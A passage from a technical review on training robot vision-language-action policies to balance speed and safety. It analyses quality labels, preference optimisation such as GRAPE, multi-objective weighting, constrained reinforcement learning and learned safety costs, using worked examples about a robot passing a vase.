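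The obstacle results are the most relevant to the vase. In simulation, the self-labelled policy made the requested detour in 75% of attempts, compared with 57% for a simpler baseline without a recogniser or labels for the new task. On a real arm, the team transferred the near and far requests from carrying an object round an obstacle to pushing a bowl. The self-labelled policy followed the requests in all 20 attempts, while the baseline did so in 11.

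These demonstrations differed by design, unlike those in most studies of mixed operators. The recogniser can also label each style with a name learned from the labelled tasks, so nobody has to work out what an arbitrary code means. But the team measured the shape of a wide detour in centimetres and did not test whether it reduced collisions. The styles were also distinct and equally common, while real operators may pass a vase at any distance.

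The method needs demonstrations of every style a user might request, and it can't recognise a style outside its fixed vocabulary. If no labelled task included careful movement, the recogniser would have no label for it.

### One score or several

An overall quality score can hide the trade-off that labels were supposed to expose. Suppose raters give the fast operator 5 for speed and 3 for care, and the careful operator 3 for speed and 5 for care. If they average the two marks, every recording gets a 4, and a policy asked for "Quality: 4" would still mix the operators. If they gave speed more weight, the fast operator would score higher, and asking for the best quality would mean asking for the fast operator's close pass.

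Scores based on progress favour speed even without a rater. Like a progress filter, they would penalise the careful operator for inspections in the corridor and give that operator's recordings the lowest quality label. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may undervalue necessary preparation and do not explicitly encode safety.

Separate labels avoid this problem. *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) gives the policy smoothness, length and success in separate text fields, and *TempoVLA* (2026) uses a phrase that requests a particular speed. Neither labels distance from obstacles, but engineers could calculate it wherever they know the obstacle's position. Owners could then request a close pass from the same policy if they valued the vase at 50 seconds, or a wide pass if they valued it at 1,000.

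With several labels, however, a user can request a combination that nobody demonstrated. In the earlier braking example, a policy that followed a request for both high speed and a narrow gap would not have enough room to stop. Hong and colleagues tested two requests together, but all four combinations appeared in their training data. π0.7's standard request could also be a combination that nobody demonstrated, if the fastest recordings of a task are not the highest rated.

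Even a label that separates the operators perfectly can make the robot more dangerous if the operators moved differently because of something only they knew. In the version of the corridor with a hidden cable, the operators advanced at once only where there was no cable. Every demonstration was safe, so all of them would get excellent quality and mistake labels. But a robot asked for the fast style would advance at once in every corridor, including those with a cable. Its average risk per cell would be 0.051, nearly twice that of the clone trained without labels.

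## Aligning the policy with ranked trajectories

Preference optimisation uses new attempts by the robot, whereas labelling sorts demonstrations that people have already recorded. A person or a program ranks the attempts by the current objective, and training makes the preferred trajectories more likely than the rejected ones. Nobody has to work out what the fast and careful operators wanted. Zhang and colleagues propose one such method, GRAPE, to address the mixed values they identify. A language model writes part of GRAPE's scoring rules.

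### From comparisons to a loss

Let r(ζ) be a score for a whole trajectory ζ. Zhang and colleagues start from a common objective for fine-tuning:

maximise: average r(ζ) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, meaning the cloned policy before this training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's trajectories have moved from the reference policy's, and β is the price of moving. The best solution has a simple form:

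π(ζ) = π_ref(ζ) × exp(r(ζ) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(ζ) = β log(π(ζ) / π_ref(ζ)) + β log Z

The derivation also needs a link between scores and choices. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies one:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Two equal scores give a 50% chance either way, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. The next step is to put the expression for r into this model. If both attempts start from the same situation with the same instruction, log Z cancels, and the loss for a chosen trajectory A and a rejected trajectory B is

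loss = − log σ(β × [log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))])

This is direct preference optimisation, a technique developed for language models, applied to whole trajectories. It needs no separate reward model. The log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, which the policy already supplies. Before training, π equals π_ref, so every pair has a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of A and halving that of B lowers the loss to 0.63.

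The cloned policy, which serves as the reference, still influences the result of this training. Suppose raters prefer the wide pass of the vase in 90% of comparisons, and β is 1. If the cloned policy passes wide half the time, the ideal trained policy does so 90% of the time. If the cloned policy passes wide only 10% of the time, the ideal trained policy does so 50% of the time. Distribution bias in the demonstrations therefore carries over, although halving β would raise the 50% in the second case to 90%.

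That calculation assumes that raters sometimes disagree. When a program always ranks the wide pass first, no finite difference in scores fits its rankings, so the loss keeps falling as the policy moves further from the reference. How far the policy moves then depends more on the length of training than on β.

The derivation also doesn't account for luck. If two attempts have the same observations and actions but only one ends by clipping the vase, the two terms in the loss cancel and the pair doesn't change the policy. A fast pass avoids the vase 96% of the time, so ranking attempts by collisions alone would rarely separate close passes from wide ones, whereas a penalty for low clearance could do so every time.

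### How GRAPE ranks attempts

In each round, the robot makes five attempts at each task with the current policy, a fine-tuned OpenVLA. A vision-language model then splits the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it to a bowl and dropping it. Other vision models locate keypoints, which are the positions of the relevant objects. GPT-4o writes a short program for each stage that calculates a cost from the keypoints and the gripper's position. The engineers specify in the prompt the kind of cost they want, such as collisions or path length.

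Zhang and colleagues combine the stage costs C₁, C₂ and so on by multiplying exponentials:

external score = exp(−C₁) × exp(−C₂) × … = exp(−(C₁ + C₂ + …))

They prefer this to a linear sum because trouble in an early stage tends to spoil later ones. But as the right-hand side shows, the product puts trajectories in exactly the same order as the summed cost, and a cost of 1 in the first stage counts no more than a cost of 1 in the last. The exponential does change the scale. If costs can't be negative, the external score always lies between 0 and 1, which matters in the next formula:

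total score = 0.01 × log π(ζ) + 0.01 × external score + 2 × success

Success is 1 if the attempt completes the task and 0 otherwise. The first term is a self-score, based on the probability the policy assigns to its own trajectory. The reasoning is that a good trajectory should score well under both an outside judge and the policy itself. However, a policy trained on mixed objectives assigns high probability mainly to trajectories that are common in its demonstrations. If the fast operator recorded 90% of the demonstrations, close passes would usually get the better self-score. Each extra step also lowers the self-score or leaves it unchanged, which disadvantages slow, careful attempts.

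The program ranks the attempts at each task by total score. It can pair each of the top m attempts with each of the bottom m, giving m² pairs, but the experiments paired only the best attempt with the worst. The policy trains on these pairs once, and the next round begins with fresh attempts. On the real robot, 75 attempts at 15 tasks produced only 15 pairs.

Ranking can only promote behaviour that appears in the robot's attempts, and five attempts may not include the wanted behaviour. If one pass in ten is wide, the chance of seeing no wide passes in five attempts is 59%.

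### One ranking in numbers

Zhang and colleagues list the safety costs that the language model wrote for the grape. In the first and last stages, the cost is 0 if the gripper is above its target and 1 otherwise. In the middle stage, each obstacle closer than 0.1 (apparently in metres) to the gripper adds 0.1 minus its distance to the cost.

Suppose the program uses these rules to score five passes by the vase, each at its closest point. A pass succeeds if the box arrives. The log-probabilities below are invented.

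| Attempt | Safety cost | Log-probability | Success | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes at 5 cm | 0.05 | −90 | 1 | 1.110 |
| Touches the vase | 0.10 | −95 | 1 | 1.059 |
| Passes at 25 cm | 0 | −110 | 1 | 0.910 |
| Passes at 5 cm, drops the box | 0.05 | −100 | 0 | −0.990 |
| Passes at 25 cm, drops the box | 0 | −120 | 0 | −1.190 |

The highest-ranked attempt is a close pass and the lowest-ranked is a wide one, so training on this pair would teach the robot to pass close, although the engineer asked for safety. Even the attempt that touched the vase ranks above the successful wide pass. The cost term can change a total by at most 0.01, as much as a difference of 1 in log-probability does. The wide pass would rank above the close pass only if its log-probability came within 0.05 of the close pass's.

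The printed costs for efficiency are too large because they count the distance to the target in steps of 1 cm. A distance of 30 cm has a cost of 30, which gives an external score of about 10⁻¹³. Nearly every attempt would have an external score close to zero, so the self-score and success would decide the ranking.

Zhang and colleagues say they chose the weights so that the three parts contribute comparably, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. They also say they lowered a threshold on collision costs to train for safety and one on path costs to train for efficiency, but the scoring formula has no threshold. The program they ran may therefore have given the costs more influence than the formula does.

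### What GRAPE changed

They trained three versions of the policy, one each for safety, efficiency and task completion. The table gives collision and success rates in per cent, and the average number of steps.

| Policy | Collisions, real | Steps, real | Success, real | Collisions, simulated | Steps, simulated | Success, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned OpenVLA | 53.33 | 142.32 | 34.61 | 66.50 | 72.68 | 27.50 |
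| Safety | 29.84 | 146.11 | 54.31 | 46.00 | 74.49 | 37.00 |
| Efficiency | 58.45 | 125.79 | 51.67 | 57.50 | 64.92 | 38.50 |
| Completion | 38.60 | 131.66 | 58.46 | 59.50 | 70.24 | 42.50 |

The paper's headline figures, a 37.44% cut in collisions and an 11.15% cut in steps, are each the average of two relative reductions. The safety version reduced collisions by 44.0% on the real robot and 30.8% in simulation, and the efficiency version reduced steps by 11.6% and 10.7%.

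Only part of these reductions came from the chosen objective. The completion version collided less than the cloned policy, by 14.7 points on the real robot and 7 points in simulation, or 63% and 34% of the safety version's improvement. It also saved 64% as many steps as the efficiency version on the real robot and 31% as many in simulation. A policy that makes fewer mistakes will often collide less and finish sooner, whichever objective it was trained for.

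The safety version's collision rate was lower than the completion version's by 8.8 percentage points on the real robot and 13.5 in simulation. The simulated rates are consistent with 50 attempts at each of four tasks. With 200 attempts per policy, the margin of error on the 13.5-point difference is about 10 points either way, before allowing for differences between training runs. The safety version also succeeded less often than the completion version and took more steps.

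The efficiency version collided more often than the cloned policy on the real robot (58.45% against 53.33%), though it collided less often in simulation. The difference on the real robot is small enough to be chance, but it is also what we would expect from the vase example, because an objective that counts only steps gives the robot no reason to avoid collisions.

### How much the scoring rules added

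All three versions learned from both failed and successful attempts, and succeeded more often than the cloned policy. Zhang and colleagues removed the parts of the score one at a time to see what each contributed. The figures are average success rates in simulation, over familiar tasks and three kinds of variation.

| How the training pairs were chosen | Success |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 29.54% |
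| Any success over any failure, at random | 34.63% |
| Full score without the success term | 34.36% |
| Full score without the external score | 36.83% |
| Full score without the self-score | 38.56% |
| Full score | 43.11% |

Without any stage costs, the policy gained 7.3 of the 13.6 points of improvement. Training on random pairs of one success and one failure gained 5.1 points. So more than half of the improvement didn't depend on scoring the objectives, and much of it may come from practising and contrasting good attempts with bad ones. A further test could clone only the chosen attempts, to separate the benefit of extra good examples from that of learning from failures.

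Removing the external score lowered performance by 6.3 points. This is surprising because, by the published formula, the score changes an attempt's total by no more than 0.01 and should seldom affect which of five attempts ranks first or last. Either the program differed from the formula, or retraining alone can shift the results by several points. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs for this comparison. More rounds of GRAPE raised average success only slightly, to 44.77% and then 44.92%.

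The appendices confirm that the team never varied the mix of objectives in the training data. For the real robot, the team recorded 320 demonstrations: 220 of pick-and-place tasks, 50 of button presses and 50 of knocking things over. For the simulated tasks in the tables above, the cloned policy learned from 100 trajectories generated by Octo, another robot policy. No human demonstrators contributed to that set, so the gains can't come from resolving a conflict between their values. GRAPE's results therefore show that ranking can steer a policy, but they don't explain why the cloned policy had failed.

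The results on unfamiliar tasks also need care, because the robot may have practised some of those tasks before the test. The simulated ranking data contained 80 attempts, at five per task, which suggests about 16 tasks, but only four tasks counted as familiar.

### Whole attempts, stages and groups

Comparing whole trajectories gives little information about which part made the difference. Suppose the rejected attempt in a pair grasps the box perfectly and then hits the vase. The loss lowers the probability of the good grasp as well as the movement that hit the vase. Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *STARE-VLA*, criticise GRAPE's loss for this and compare attempts one stage at a time. They compare a stage only if the robot completed the one before it, and they divide each log-probability ratio by the number of steps.

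They report success rates of 98.0% and 96.4% on two simulated benchmarks. Their training begins with cloning and ends with reinforcement learning, so those rates don't measure the effect of stage comparisons alone. Finer scoring also needs a suitable cost function for every stage. For reaching an object, Xu, Zhai and colleagues use the gripper's average distance from it. A similar cost function for carrying the box, based on distance from the destination, would favour the direct route past the vase.

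Reinforcement learning has also become a stronger alternative than the GRAPE paper suggested. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits the size of each update. Their main runs took about 42 hours on one graphics processor. On a simulated pick-and-place task, PPO did better than preference training modelled on GRAPE. The comparison used two training runs per method and replaced GRAPE's detailed score with a sparse reward for completing stages. Liu and colleagues suspect that this reward made trajectories hard to tell apart, and that the stored attempts differed too much from what the policy did as it changed. GRAPE collects fresh attempts in each round, which should reduce the second problem. PPO still needs a written reward and a lot of practice.

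Some methods score each attempt against the average of its group instead of forming pairs. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) notes that a group provides no training signal when all its attempts earn the same reward, and it defines success and quality as separate objectives. If five passes all deliver the box and only success counts, the robot learns nothing about clearance. GRAPE would still select a best and a worst pass from those five, but under the published weights the self-score would usually determine which ones.

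### Diffusion policies and the pull of old data

OpenVLA's discrete action tokens make the probability of a trajectory easy to calculate, but this probability is harder to calculate for diffusion policies. Shan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, use the policy's error in removing noise as a substitute. The more accurately the policy recovers a recorded action from a noisy copy, the more likely it is to produce that action.

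Shan and colleagues also found a weakness in the loss. It depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected behaviour, so training can lower the loss by making both less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls further. The lost probability goes to actions that appear in neither, and the robot may start to do things unlike anything in its data. They observed this with the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), and more severely without any penalty.

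Their remedy reverses the direction of the penalty to KL(π_ref ‖ π), known as forward KL. In practice, this means continuing to clone the whole dataset during preference training. The table shows how much performance changed during that stage, as a percentage of its starting level. The first three tasks use a simulated arm, and the others use simulated bodies that have to move forwards.

| Task | Forward penalty | Usual penalty | No penalty |
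|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | +40.0 | +21.7 | −42.1 |
| Open a drawer | +47.2 | +6.9 | −73.7 |
| Press a button | +58.6 | +60.9 | −100.0 |
| Walker2d | +75.4 | −88.7 | −95.1 |
| Hopper | +64.8 | −33.9 | −98.4 |
| HalfCheetah | +14.9 | −45.3 | −100.6 |

A program supplied the preferences, so the raters never disagreed about the aim.

With mixed-objective data, the forward penalty would preserve unwanted behaviour as well. Suppose the cloned policy passes close half the time, and the reward for passing wide is higher by ten times the weight on the penalty. Under the usual penalty, the ideal policy would pass close about once in 22,000 attempts. Under the forward penalty, it would still pass close nearly 5% of the time, because that penalty is large when the policy abandons any behaviour in the data. An engineer could avoid this by cloning only the acceptable demonstrations during this stage,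 but that means filtering the data, which preference training seemed to make unnecessary.

### When demonstrations narrow the search

Demonstrations can also reduce the number of comparisons people need to make. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) proves this for an algorithm called BRIDGE. BRIDGE trains a policy to imitate n demonstrations, then draws a boundary around it wide enough to contain the expert's policy with high probability. People compare only policies inside the boundary, whose radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

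The proof limits the regret, which is the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds of comparisons. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the limit is

√T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n × γ)

where γ is the smallest probability, above zero, with which the expert reaches any combination of situation and action at a given step. With 100 rounds, increasing the demonstrations from 100 to 10,000 cuts the first term from 8.3 to 1.0 and divides the second by ten. In four simulated environments, BRIDGE had lower regret than cloning alone or preference learning alone.

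The theory assumes that all the demonstrations come from one expert, whose policy is also the best one by the raters' standard. Pooled data from two operators violate this assumption. BRIDGE measures the difference between policies by the Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities of whole trajectories and runs from 0 to 1. In the corridor of ten cells, the memoryless clone is more than 0.98 away from both the fast and the careful operator's policy, because almost none of its runs look like either's. Enough additional data would therefore shrink the boundary until it excluded both operators' policies, and the comparisons could never recover the one the owner preferred.

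Macuglia and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they set the radius too small by hand, which left the best policies outside the boundary and hurt performance. They also tested how random errors in the demonstrations affected the search. With 1,000 clean demonstrations, only 8.0% of the candidate policies remained inside the boundary, compared with 95.4% when each action had a 20% chance of being random. Random errors thus made the demonstrations much less useful for narrowing the search, but the test didn't include experts with conflicting aims.

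### Comparisons by a vision-language model

Researchers working on robot arms have mostly compared preference training with ordinary cloning. In *VL-DPO*, a study of driving, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) also compared it with cloning the behaviour that people rated highest. They started with a model that had learned to predict traffic by imitation and had it generate 12 possible paths for a car over the next five seconds. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro camera images and a top-down view of each path, and it reasoned through the risks and picked one. Pairing the chosen path with each of the others gave 11 pairs per scene.

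People had already scored three paths in every scene on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how well the driving model's paths matched those scores, and how far they were on average from the path people liked best.

| Further training | Human rating | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Model-made comparisons only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Cloning the top-rated human path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
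| Cloning plus human comparisons | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Cloning plus model-made comparisons | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Comparisons made by a model, used alone, raised the rating much less than cloning the path people had rated highest. The comparisons helped most when added to that cloning. If this holds for robot arms, choosing demonstrations for the right objective may help more than cleverly ranking attempts by a policy that learned from the wrong mix of demonstrations.

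Gemini's comparisons led to a better rating than people's did, but also to a larger distance. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest that human scores were noisier and gave at most three pairs per scene. Because the number of pairs differed, the result doesn't show that Gemini judged each pair better than people did.

### When the raters want different things

In one of their examples, a pedestrian has almost finished crossing the road where there is no designated crossing. The cloned policies hold back, while the preference-trained policy drives on more efficiently. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues regard this as a sign that it understands the scene better. But a more cautious passenger might prefer to wait, and the comparisons don't record the standard of caution Gemini applied.

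Pooled rankings can therefore hide objectives, as pooled ratings can. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls this the problem of hidden context. Preference learning assumes that the model's input includes everything the raters based their judgements on, and it can produce strange or undesirable results when that is false.

Suppose six of ten raters value the vase at 50 seconds and four value it at 1,000. For the first six, the close pass means a loss of 8 seconds and the wide pass 12.5, so they choose the close pass. For the other four, the losses are 46 and 22, so they choose the wide pass. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled choices scores the close pass higher because 60% of raters chose it. But the wide pass has the lower average loss across all ten raters, 16.3 seconds against 23.2, because the minority's preference is much stronger, and the pooled score doesn't capture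 that strength.

*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide range can reveal that something is missing from the data, and a cautious system can avoid options that might be very bad for someone. In this example, such a system would choose the wide pass, whose worst cost is 22. However, the raters' choices between two passes don't show how strongly they felt, so the estimate would need other comparisons or assumptions. The paper leaves open when such estimates are accurate.

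Another solution is to ask raters narrower questions. An engineer can't change afterwards what an operator was trying to do, but can ask every rater which pass stayed further from the vase and, separately, which was faster. Raters with different values should largely agree on both answers. How to weigh distance from the vase against speed remains a separate decision.

Cost functions written by a language model also mix values. GRAPE's printed safety code gives a penalty of 1 for a gripper at the wrong height, but at most 0.1 for touching an obstacle. If the scoring program applies each rule once, approaching a grape from below is penalized at least ten times as heavily as hitting something on the way. The robot's owner probably never chose that ratio, but an engineer can find it in the code and change it.

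### One policy for several trade-offs

Even perfectly consistent rankings fix one trade-off at a time, and GRAPE's safety, efficiency and completion versions are three separate policies. Yang, Wu and Jing (2026), in *MO-VLA*, make this criticism of preference training in general and keep the objectives apart. After cloning demonstrations, their policy practises in simulation with one reward for efficiency and another for safety. At the start of each practice attempt, the program picks a pair of weights, and the policy learns to maximise

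w₁ × efficiency + w₂ × safety

for those weights. The weights are also an input to the policy, where they scale and shift the signals in the layers that produce actions. When the robot is in use, a language model translates the user's words into weights, so "open the drawer carefully" might become 0.3 for efficiency and 0.7 for safety.

On the drawer task, MO-VLA's rewards shifted steadily from efficiency to safety across five instructions ranging from "rapidly" to "precisely". At each extreme, it came close to a policy trained for that objective alone. The cloned policy barely responded to the change in wording. Across eight simulated tasks, MO-VLA averaged a 90% success rate, compared with 64% for the cloned policy and 88% for reinforcement learning with a single reward.

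This comes closer than GRAPE to what the vase example requires, since one policy could serve both owners. But the team tested the range of trade-offs on only one task, in simulation, and someone had to design both rewards. The safety reward favoured small, smooth movements and had no term for obstacles, so a robot could earn it even while moving gently into a vase.

The weights also depend on the units. If efficiency is measured in seconds and safety in collisions, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 make a collision as bad as 2.3 lost seconds. The wide pass is better only if a collision counts as more than 200 lost seconds, so a robot with these weights would pass close, even if they were meant to make it careful. An owner who considers breaking the vase as bad as losing 1,000 seconds would need a safety weight of 0.999. With any safety weight below 1, a large enough time saving can still justify a collision.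 An explicit safety limit would prevent that trade-off.

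## Treating safety as a constraint

An owner may find it easier to state how many collisions are acceptable than how many seconds one collision is worth. Constrained training sets a limit on the expected value of a safety measure, such as the number of collisions, and the policy maximises its task reward within that limit. GRAPE's safety version, by contrast, reduced collisions without a target number.

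### The constrained decision process

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning. It lists the situations, the actions, the probabilities of what follows each action, and the reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more safety costs, each with its own limit. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, a paper on learning safe policies from recordings, give the standard problem. For a single cost and a task that always ends, it reduces to

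maximise: expected total reward

subject to: expected total cost ≤ b

If the cost is 1 when the arm hits something and 0 otherwise, b is the number of collisions allowed per attempt, on average.

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training:

score = expected reward − λ × (expected cost − b)

λ ← max(0, λ + k × (measured cost − b))

The program trains the policy to raise the score, and after each round it measures the cost and updates λ. The penalty grows while the cost is above the limit and shrinks while the cost is below it, at a speed set by k. In the vase example the reward is minus the time taken, so λ is again the penalty for a collision, in seconds. But here the engineer chooses b, and training finds λ.

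Suppose the limit is 2%, k is 1,000, and the policy adapts fully in each round. Each round of close passes (6 seconds, 4% risk) raises λ by 20, and each round of wide ones (12 seconds, 1% risk) lowers it by 10. Starting from 50, λ reaches 210 after eight rounds and the policy switches to the wide pass. After that, λ stays near 200, the value at which the two passes are equally good.

A fixed weight that works on one table can fail on another. With λ fixed at 250, the wide pass costs 14.5 and the close pass 16, so the robot goes wide. On the more crowded table from earlier, where the wide route takes 30 seconds, the costs are 32.5 and 16, so the robot passes close and its collision rate rises to 4%. With the 2% limit instead of a fixed weight, λ would rise to about 800 on the crowded table and the average collision rate would stay at 2%.

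But the limit applies only to the average. The fastest policy that meets it picks a route at random and passes close a third of the time, since ⅓ × 4% + ⅔ × 1% = 2%. An owner who wants to rule out close passes needs a different cost, such as 1 for any pass within 10 cm, and a limit of zero. A limit can also be too low for either pass to meet. At 0.5%, for example, λ would keep rising, perhaps until the robot learned to leave the box where it was.

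Checking the limit also takes many attempts. An engineer needs 149 passes in a row without a collision to be 95% confident that the true collision rate is below 2%.

### Constrained training for vision-language-action models

*SafeVLA* (2025), by Borong Zhang and colleagues, applied this approach to a VLA. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, describe it as one of the first safety-alignment methods for such models. It trains an existing policy further with constrained reinforcement learning in Safety-CHORES, a simulated environment that Zhang and colleagues built for the purpose. Each safety violation in the simulator adds to a total cost, and the Lagrangian penalty holds down the expected total. Zhang and colleagues reported a total safety cost about 84% lower than the previous best method's, with a slightly higher success rate.

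Somebody still had to decide what counts as a violation and write it into the simulator. The cost is also defined only for that environment, as Fan and colleagues point out, so the figure is weak evidence of how the method would perform elsewhere. It isn't evidence about mixed demonstrators either, because the training adds a new objective and doesn't depend on what the original operators wanted.

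Later papers object to the soft penalty. According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), penalising expected cost often allows some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Its method estimates from camera images which situations are still safe. The policy pursues reward within this safe region and concentrates on recovery near the edge. People write a rubric instead of labelling costs, and a vision-language model follows it to supply the safety scores. Over five benchmarks, the method cut the safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA.

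*VLSA* (2025) raises a different objection, that nothing in the finished policy enforces the limit while the robot is moving, however well it was trained. It adds a layer that applies explicit constraints during movement. *SafeDojo* (2026) addresses the danger of the training itself, since a robot that learns from violations has to commit some. It uses a video model of the world to predict future safety costs. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, still finds only limited evidence for safety methods that work by shaping the policy.

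### How far success and safety come apart

SafeVLA-Bench, which comes from a different team than SafeVLA, measures how safely ordinary policies work. Fan and colleagues took two existing sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO (on a tabletop) and RoboCasa-365 (in a kitchen), and left the tasks and success rules unchanged. They checked each recorded attempt for eight kinds of violation, including a contact force above 200 newtons, a push that moves a bystander object more than 5 mm, and a tilt of more than 15° while carrying something. Each check applies only where it makes sense, so the robot may tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack.

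The table shows a few of the 27 results as percentages. The last column is the share of successful attempts that included a violation.

| Model | Tasks | Success | Attempts without a violation | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Tabletop | 69.4 | 77.4 | 15.6 |
| π0.5 | Tabletop | 96.6 | 77.6 | 22.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | Tabletop | 97.9 | 80.9 | 17.9 |
| π0.5 | Kitchen | 42.3 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
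| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Kitchen | 81.9 | 50.1 | 46.0 |

All fifteen models with more than 90% success on the tabletop broke a rule in 18% to 28% of their attempts. In the kitchen, between 38% and 56% of each model's successes were unsafe. Xiaomi's model succeeded almost twice as often as π0.5, yet the share of successes that included a violation was nearly the same for both. Success and safety are related, since 58% of failures broke a rule compared with 22% of successes. But a leaderboard that counts only successes would rank Xiaomi's model first of nine in the kitchen, although it ranks sixth for safety.

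Some of these violations may reflect the rules rather than the policies. On one kitchen task, moving an item from a drawer to a counter, every success by every model broke at least one rule. Either the task is nearly impossible without hard contact, or the rules are too strict for it. The simulator's contact forces are also imprecise, although 4 of 26 successful attempts in a small test on a real arm were unsafe too.

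Fan and colleagues didn't vary who gave the demonstrations, so their results can't show whether mixed aims cause the violations. They suggest a simpler explanation: training penalises errors in the predicted action, and the success rule checks only whether the robot reaches the goal, so nothing penalises an unsafe route. The results for two models trained with reinforcement learning fit this explanation, since they avoided violations in 76% and 78% of their tabletop attempts, no better than most of the cloned models.

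The same checks can supply training data. Fan and colleagues built 607 pairs from 1,600 attempts by π0.5. Both attempts in each pair started from the same position and succeeded, but only one was safe. Preference optimisation on these pairs raised the share of safe attempts from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Because both attempts in a pair succeed, the success term can't outweigh the safety term as it did in GRAPE's published formula. However, this training sets no limit on unsafe behaviour, and about one attempt in eleven was still unsafe.

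### Inferring costs from undesirable examples

A simulator can count violations, but recorded demonstrations seldom include a cost. Several recent methods try to learn one from a small amount of human judgement. Most of their tests use DSRL, a public collection of simulated recordings. DSRL's creators produced it by training many policies under different cost limits (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026, *PREFINE*). These policies are the demonstrators, and they differ in how they trade reward against safety, which is closer to mixed objectives than most of the evidence on robot arms. However, they are programs, and their tasks are mainly running under a speed limit, driving, and steering around hazards.

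OSIL needs a few dozen recordings that somebody has marked as undesirable and a large unlabelled pool. It trains a cost model that gives each step a number between 0 and 1, and it compares the totals for whole stretches of behaviour. The totals for marked recordings should come out higher than those for the pool. Some pool recordings are just as dangerous, but on average they are less so, and in the tests that was enough. The policy then minimises

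loss = − average log π(a | s) + α × expected future cost of the policy's own actions

The first term is ordinary cloning of the pool. It stands in for the missing reward, on the assumption that everyone in the pool did the task well. The weight α is a base value divided by the average of exp(cost of the recorded action − cost of the policy's action). Each action's cost includes the costs likely to follow from it. α is 2.7 times the base value if the policy's actions have costs 1 unit higher than the recorded ones, and 0.37 times if their costs are 1 unit lower.

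The penalty rises when the policy becomes more dangerous, as in the Lagrangian method. But the limit b, which is part of the problem as Burnwal and colleagues define it, does not appear in the loss. The penalty therefore depends on how the policy compares with the recordings, not on a chosen level of risk.

With 50 marked recordings per task, OSIL's safety on six simulated tasks was comparable to that of a method given the true costs and rewards. Overall, it did nearly 2.8 times as well on safety as the best competing method. On the one task where the number of marked recordings was varied, performance fell gradually as the number dropped from 50 to 5. OSIL still did better than its competitors when a fifth of the marked recordings were mislabelled. It failed, as did all the competing methods, when the marked recordings showed the task being done badly as well as dangerously, because a few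 dozen examples can't cover the many ways to do a task badly.

In the vase example, a person would mark some close passes and leave the other recordings unmarked. The cost model might then learn to penalise speed, because the fast operator made all the marked passes and the marks don't show what was wrong with them. Inferred rewards have the same ambiguity. Adding fast movements across an empty table to the pool would help the model distinguish speed from closeness.

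Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *SafeMIL*, deal differently with the danger hidden in the pool. They compare groups of recordings instead of single ones. If a fraction p of the pool is safe, a random group of K recordings contains at least one safe recording with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 10%, this probability is 10% for a single recording, 81% for a group of 16 and 99.9% for a group of 64. A large group from the pool should therefore have a lower average cost than a group of marked recordings. After learning the cost, SafeMIL clones the pool, weighting each recording by exp(−cost / β). A smaller β gives high-cost recordings less weight relative to low-cost ones.

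This method is a form of the reweighting described earlier, with a learned safety score. It needs the same human input as OSIL. The tests used 50 marked recordings alongside 200 unlabelled ones. The paper reports a median safety result 3.7 times better than that of the best competing method, but the ratio is hard to interpret because the paper uses another trained policy's result as the zero point. On one navigation task, a competing method was safer.

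### Safe and unsafe examples together

PREFINE adjusts a policy that already does its task well but takes too many risks. It uses 100 recordings marked safe and 20 marked unsafe. At each recorded step, it also draws an action from the policy being trained. Training favours the recorded action if the recording is safe and the policy's own action if it is unsafe. The policy also continues to clone the safe recordings. Without this cloning, the policy's reward collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps.

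Verma and colleagues say that PREFINE reduces constraint violations and catastrophic failures by over 60% while keeping the original performance. Their results for 12 simulated tasks support the claimed reduction better than the claim about performance. Below are the averages over all 12 tasks and the results for two individual tasks. The cost limit is 1.

| Tasks | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
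|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 5.65 | 0.36 |
| AntVelocity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 8.04 | 0.13 |
| CarCircle | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.58 | 1.23 |

The average cost fell by 94%, but the reward fell by a quarter, and the cost on CarCircle stayed above the limit. The results compare better with filtering, where policies that cloned only the safe recordings broke the limit on six of the 12 tasks. The unsafe examples and the comparisons therefore seem to have helped.

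A person has to supply the original policy and sort the examples. In these tests, a program sorted them using the true costs and a fixed limit. A person sorting recordings by eye would have to apply a similar standard consistently.

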